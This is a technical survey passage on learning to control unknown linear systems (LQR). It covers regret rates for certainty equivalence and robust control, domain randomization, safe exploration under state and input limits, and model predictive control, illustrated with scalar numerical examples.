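Their argument compares systems that look identical under the optimal gain. In the scalar example, all systems with a = 1.01 + 0.925Δ and b = 1 + Δ have the same closed-loop factor at the gain −0.925, but their optimal gains differ by an amount roughly proportional to Δ. To learn Δ, an algorithm has to deviate from the inputs that this gain prescribes. If the squared deviations sum to S, they add regret of order S and leave a squared error of about 1/S in the estimate of Δ, which adds regret of order T/S over the run. The total, S + T/S, is smallest when S is about √T, which makes the total of order √T as well.

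Simchowitz and Foster also determined how the lowest achievable regret depends on dimension. For n states and d inputs, it grows as √(d²nT), up to logarithmic factors, and certainty equivalence with random noise achieves this rate. More sophisticated exploration can therefore improve the constants and logarithmic factors in this problem, but not the growth in T or in the dimensions. For a system with 100 states and one input, the rate is about 10√T, compared with about 1,000√T in the 2019 analysis by Mania and colleagues. The newer result also doesn't require controllability, the 2019 assumption that the inputs can steer the system to any state.

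The lower bound applies when the engineer knows little about the system in advance. *Controller Identifiability* describes the exceptions for systems close to a known model. Logarithmic regret is possible there if every change to the model that cannot be detected under optimal feedback also leaves the optimal gain unchanged. Otherwise, no algorithm can guarantee regret better than √T near that model.

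Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) show in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* that removing the penalty on control effort can be enough to meet the condition. In the scalar case with r = 0, the optimal gain is −a/b. Systems that behave identically under this gain have the same ratio a/b, and so the same optimal gain, which means the engineer doesn't need to tell them apart. Certainty equivalence then has expected regret of order (log T)² after a short exploration phase. Vignola and colleagues add that such rates make sense only for expected regret, because the realized cost fluctuates by order √T even under the optimal controller.

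### When caution still pays

The argument for robust synthesis now depends on what happens before the model is accurate. Mania and colleagues stress that their theorem needs a much smaller ε than the robust guarantee does to ensure that certainty equivalence stabilizes the system. In the scalar example with q = 10, their theorem requires an error below about one millionth, while the 2017 guarantee for the robust controller applies up to 0.095. Much of this gap comes from the proofs, since a direct calculation shows that certainty equivalence stabilizes this system for any errors in a and b up to about 0.4.

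The danger is real when effort is penalized heavily relative to the state, as in the earlier example with q = 0.001. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a = 1.05, b = 1, q = 1 and r = 1000, in which only a is unknown. An estimate of 1.01 is off by less than 4%, yet certainty equivalence then gives a gain of −0.0424 and an unstable closed-loop factor of about 1.008. A robust controller stabilizes the system for any uncertainty interval that contains the true value and lies between 0.3 and 1.8.

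In the same paper, Fujinami and colleagues also study a robust controller that minimizes the worst gap between its own cost and the optimum over a confidence set. They prove that its excess cost falls as 1/N after N experiments, improving on the earlier bound of 1/√N. Since ε falls as 1/√N, the excess cost is again quadratic in ε. The bound still has a larger constant than the one for certainty equivalence. They conjecture that this difference is unavoidable but have no lower bound to prove it. Their controller is hard to compute and differs from the one in the 2018 algorithm, so the result doesn't directly improve the T^(2/3) guarantee. It does suggest that the slower rate came from the analysis rather than from robust control itself.

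An engineer can also combine the two approaches. In their 2017 paper, Dean and colleagues tested a design that requires robust stability but leaves sensitivity to model error out of the cost. It did better than the fully robust version when errors were small. Mania and colleagues explain that the stability requirement then no longer restricts the solution, so the procedure returns the certainty-equivalent controller.

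Domain randomization, a common technique in robotics, is another compromise. It chooses the controller with the lowest average cost over many systems sampled from the confidence set. Fujinami and colleagues prove that it eventually becomes as efficient as certainty equivalence. In 500 simulated repetitions on the three-state system with the small state penalty, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomization then improved faster than robust control. So far, only experiments show its advantage with little data, since its proven guarantee requires at least as much data as the one for certainty equivalence.

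All these methods can do badly if the first controller doesn't stabilize the system. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* addresses this case with an algorithm that keeps two estimates. Least squares narrows the range of plausible parameters, while a second estimate changes at every step to make the system follow a stable reference model. Exploration is needed only to bring the cost down to the optimum, not for stability, and regret is again of order √T. In 1,000 simulated runs on the three-state system, the new algorithm did about as well as certainty equivalence when the initial controller was stabilizing. When a large initial error made the first gains destabilizing, certainty equivalence and the 2018 method, which is designed to be robust to moderate model error, both eventually recovered, but only after large initial costs that the new algorithm mostly avoided. The comparison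 used systems that satisfy the new algorithm's structural assumption, and the other methods were given the same knowledge.

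## From stability to safety: learning under state and input limits

A stabilizing controller makes the effect of each disturbance die away, but it doesn't keep the state within any particular limits. A stable server room can still overheat for a few minutes, and a stable drone can drift into a wall. The input is limited too, because motors and heaters have a maximum output. None of the guarantees described so far covers these limits, and exploration noise makes the system more likely to exceed them.

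### Chance constraints and robust constraints

A chance constraint requires a limit to hold with at least a stated probability at each step. In the scalar example at the optimal gain, the state's long-run standard deviation is about 1.004, so the state is below 1.65 with 95% probability at each step. A 95% chance constraint with a limit of 1.65 therefore allows an average of about 50 crossings in 1,000 steps. For a 95% chance of no crossings in 1,000 steps, the limit would have to be about 3.9.

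A robust constraint requires the limit to hold for every disturbance in a bounded set. Suppose the noise in the example is uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which also gives a variance of 1. If every disturbance takes its largest value, the state approaches 1.73/(1 − 0.085) = 1.89 at the optimal gain and 1.73/(1 − 0.51) = 3.53 at a gain of −0.5. Both gains stabilize the system, but only the optimal gain satisfies a robust limit of 2.5.

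Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no controller can satisfy a robust constraint under it. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, instead limit the expected next state, ax + bu, which a controller that knew a and b could set exactly. In the scalar example with Gaussian noise, keeping the expected next state within ±0.14 is enough to keep the actual state within ±4.2 for 1,000 steps with probability 95%. When the noise is bounded, a limit on the expected next state is equivalent to a robust constraint on the actual state.

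### The demand-forecasting experiment

In the 2018 paper, Dean and colleagues tested state limits on their three-state test system, whose dynamics were known. The disturbances represented changes in the number of jobs arriving at a server farm, and each depended on the previous one through an unknown matrix. The objective weighted control effort 1,000 times as heavily as state deviation, as it might if the engineer set the weights from energy prices. Such weights lead to large states. In the scalar system with independent noise, setting q = 1 and r = 1000 raises the state's standard deviation under optimal control from about 1 to about 4.

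Dean and colleagues added a constraint to the design program that bounded the system response. On the estimated model, the total effect of past noise on the state could be at most 0.1 times the largest noise value. Model error could multiply this by up to 1/(1 − 0.98), or 50, so the guaranteed limit on the state was five times the largest noise value. In 500 trials, the unconstrained design produced large states and the constrained design produced much more moderate ones.

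The guarantee requires a valid bound on the error in the disturbance model, and either bounded noise or a noise bound that holds with high probability over a finite run. For example, Gaussian noise with unit variance in three coordinates stays within ±4.3 for 1,000 steps with 95% probability, so the guaranteed limit on the state would be about 21.5.

This experiment avoids the hardest part of safe learning. The input has no effect on the disturbances, so an engineer can learn how they behave just by observing them. If the plant itself is unknown, the engineer has to vary the input to learn about it, and those variations can push the state over the limit.

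### Exploring within the limits

In *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019) study an unknown plant. They assume bounded disturbances and a coarse initial model with known error bounds. Their controller adds bounded random inputs for exploration and must keep both state and input within limits while it collects data.

System level synthesis suits this problem because the state is a sum of past disturbances, each multiplied by a response. The state is largest when every disturbance has its largest size and its least favorable sign, and it then equals the disturbance bound times the sum of the absolute responses. In the scalar example, that sum is 1 + 0.085 + 0.007 + …, or about 1.093. A limit on the state therefore becomes a convex constraint on the responses. The program tightens this constraint to allow for model error and treats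 the exploration inputs as part of the disturbance. If the program has a solution, the resulting controller stabilizes the true system and keeps it within the limits.

In the scalar example with uniform noise and a limit of 2.5, an engineer who knows a and b exactly can use the gain −0.925 and add exploration inputs of up to about 0.56. If a and b may each be off by 0.1, the largest safe exploration input falls to about 0.08. Changing the gain to −1.01 allows exploration inputs of up to about 0.24 and raises the average cost without exploration only from 10.93 to 11.02. A controller meant for learning should therefore hold the state closer to zero than one meant only to minimize cost.

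After T steps the engineer refits the model and designs a final controller. The benchmark is the best linear controller that meets the same limits with the true model known. With high probability, the final controller's relative excess cost is at most of order

(σ_w/σ_η)·√((n + d)/T) + M,

where σ_w and σ_η now bound the disturbances and the exploration inputs, and the formula omits constants that depend on the system. M is the relative cost of tightening the limits to allow for model error. If the best controller stays clear of the limits, M is zero once the model is accurate enough. If it reaches them, M is positive for any nonzero error bound.

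Dean and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator, a simple model of position and velocity, with states limited to ±8 and inputs to ±4. With error bounds of 0.1, the program found safe controllers that could explore with inputs of up to 0.5, five times the disturbance bound. The cost guarantee required a more accurate model than safe exploration did, because the tightened problem that defines M had no solution for errors of 0.05 or more. For errors of 0.03 or less, M was close to zero.

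The 2019 paper doesn't contain a regret bound of order T^(2/3), although Schiffer and Janson credit it with one. Its method learns first and controls afterwards, and Dean and colleagues leave the online version to future work. A rough calculation suggests this rate. Exploring for T^(2/3) steps gives a model error of order T^(−1/3), and an excess cost per step proportional to that error adds up to order T^(2/3) over the remaining steps. But a proof would also have to bound M and show that switching controllers is safe.

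Switching between controllers can violate a limit that each controller satisfies on its own. The earlier example of unstable switching had two closed-loop matrices, one with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and the other with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). If disturbances are at most 1 in each coordinate and the system starts at zero, either controller alone keeps both states within ±10. Under the first controller, the states can come close to 10 and 2. Switching to the second controller at that moment can raise the second state to nearly 22 in one step.

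### Regret bounds under limits

*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) gives a safe way to switch and proves a regret bound of order T^(2/3) under robust constraints. Two later papers prove bounds of order √T. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025, the second paper under that title) does so for systems with one state and one input. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) does so for any number of states and inputs, but under chance constraints.

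The exponents are not directly comparable, because the three results make different assumptions and measure regret against different policies:

| | Li and colleagues | Schiffer and Janson | Hutchinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Robust, on state and input | On the expected next state | Chance constraints on state and input |
| Noise | Bounded | Known distribution with tails no heavier than Gaussian | Gaussian |
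| Benchmark, with the model known | Best constant gain that always meets the limits | Best truncated linear controller | Best constant gain that meets the same chance constraints |
| Starting assumption | A small set of models that one known gain stabilizes, and a gain that meets the limits with room to spare | Ranges for a and b, and a known controller that is safe with a small margin | A known stable policy that meets the constraints with room to spare, and a bound on A and B |
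| Regret, up to logarithms | T^(2/3) | √T | √T |

Li and colleagues' algorithm computes costs as if the estimated model were exact but enforces the limits for every model in the confidence set. To switch policies, it first finds an intermediate policy that is safe under both the old and the new confidence sets. It then moves gradually from the old policy to the intermediate one, and from there to the new one. The input limits always hold, but the state limits hold throughout the run with a probability that the user chooses, because a confidence set may fail to contain the true system.

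State or input limits can remove the quadratic dependence on model error that gives certainty equivalence its √T regret. For example, in the scalar system with q = 1, r = 1000, uniform noise and a robust state limit of 3, the constant gain that meets the limit at the lowest average cost is about −0.587, with a cost of 421. Tightening the limit to 2.9 to allow for model error adds about 20 to the cost, and tightening it to 2.8 adds about 42. The increase is nearly proportional to the margin because the limit keeps the gain away from the cost's minimum, where the cost curve is flat.

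The controller must also leave a margin within the state and input limits for exploration noise, so the noise adds regret in proportion to its size rather than its variance. Li and colleagues therefore explore for only about T^(2/3) steps in an episode of length T and add no noise in the rest. With noise throughout the episode, the same argument would give a regret bound of order T^(3/4) at best.

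Schiffer and Janson's benchmark, a truncated linear controller, applies a constant gain unless that would take the expected next state past the limit, in which case it chooses the input that puts that state exactly on the limit. With the optimal gain of −0.925 and the limit of ±0.14 from the Gaussian example, it makes this correction whenever the state is beyond ±1.7, which happens in about 9% of steps. The best safe constant gain would be a much weaker benchmark, because under Gaussian noise the only gain that always keeps the expected next state within a limit is −1.01, which cancels the state completely.

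Their algorithm first explores for about √T steps with the known safe controller. If, under the estimated model, the noise will rarely push the system to its limits, the algorithm then uses the certainty-equivalent gain with occasional corrections. At each step, the probability of a correction and the cost it adds are both of order T^(−1/4), so corrections add about √T to the total cost over the run.

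If the noise often pushes the system to its limits, the corrections help the algorithm learn. Under the constant gain, the pairs (x, u) lie on one line. During a correction they lie near another, with slope −a/b, so the algorithm can estimate both a and b from the two groups together. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration" in their 2024 paper. The model error falls as 1/√t without any added noise, so a cost proportional to that error adds up to only order √T. Their theorem in that paper gave √T only when the noise was large relative to the limits, and T^(2/3) otherwise. The 2025 result removes this condition for truncated linear controllers.

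Hutchinson and colleagues build on Cohen and colleagues' optimistic semidefinite program, which optimizes over the long-run covariance of state and input. For a Gaussian state with mean zero, a 95% chance constraint at a limit β means the standard deviation is at most β/1.645. The equivalent limit on the variance is linear in the covariance, so the program can include it directly.

The optimistic solution may be unsafe, because it relies on a favorable guess about the system. The algorithm mixes the optimistic solution's covariance with that of the known safe policy, giving the optimistic part the largest weight that passes a pessimistic test. Hutchinson and colleagues call this scaled-back optimism. As the data accumulate, the safe policy's share shrinks fast enough for √T regret. The algorithm also changes its target covariance slowly and uses slightly delayed data, so that the true covariance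 stays close to the target at every step.

Choosing a tiny failure probability is not enough to make this result nearly robust. Keeping the expected number of limit crossings in T steps below one requires a per-step failure probability δ below 1/T. But the constant in the regret bound is polynomial in 1/δ, so it would grow with T, and the theorem would no longer guarantee √T regret.

It still appears to be unknown whether √T regret is possible under robust constraints in more than one dimension. Hutchinson and colleagues say that some of their techniques do not apply directly to robust constraints, and that it is unclear whether Schiffer and Janson's approach extends beyond one dimension. No algorithm can do better than √T in general, because a problem with very loose limits is practically unconstrained.

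### What a safe starting policy concedes

All these methods need either a safe policy at the start or a model good enough to design one. Schiffer and Janson point out that without such knowledge, no first input is safe for every possible system. They add that, apart from a small margin, their assumption amounts to being able to identify some safe controller. The algorithms therefore start from a safe policy and reduce its cost without losing safety, but they don't solve the problem of finding that first policy.

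This is a stronger assumption than the 2018 algorithm's initial stabilizing controller. In the scalar example, the gain −0.925 remains stabilizing for errors in a and b of up to about 0.475, but with uniform noise and a limit of 2.5 it is safe only for errors of up to about 0.115, even without exploration. The constant in Hutchinson and colleagues' bound is polynomial in the inverse of the starting policy's safety margin, so a policy that barely meets the constraints gives a weak guarantee.

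When a safe policy is available but the model is too uncertain, Li and colleagues suggest exploring with that policy until the model is accurate enough to start their algorithm. This is realistic for a machine that already runs safely but inefficiently. If a new machine has no known safe policy, the regret bounds don't provide a way to find one.

### Model predictive control

Engineers often handle limits with model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies the first one, and plans again from the new state. The planning problem includes the limits as constraints. Learning-based versions update the model as data arrive. Proofs usually establish recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

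Many robust versions treat model error as an extra disturbance and use the state and input limits to bound its size. If a and b may each be off by up to ε, the extra disturbance is at most ε times the sum of the two limits. Dean and colleagues point out that, counterintuitively, looser limits make the assumed disturbance larger. Their own bound, based on system responses, doesn't depend on the limits, but it grows with the size of the initial state.

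According to Li and colleagues, most robust adaptive MPC methods guarantee that the state and input stay within their limits but do not bound regret over a finite run. They cite two exceptions from 2020, one that has to restart the system from a safe state and one that has no state constraints. Their own T^(2/3) regret bound also holds when regret is measured against an established robust MPC method that is given the true model.
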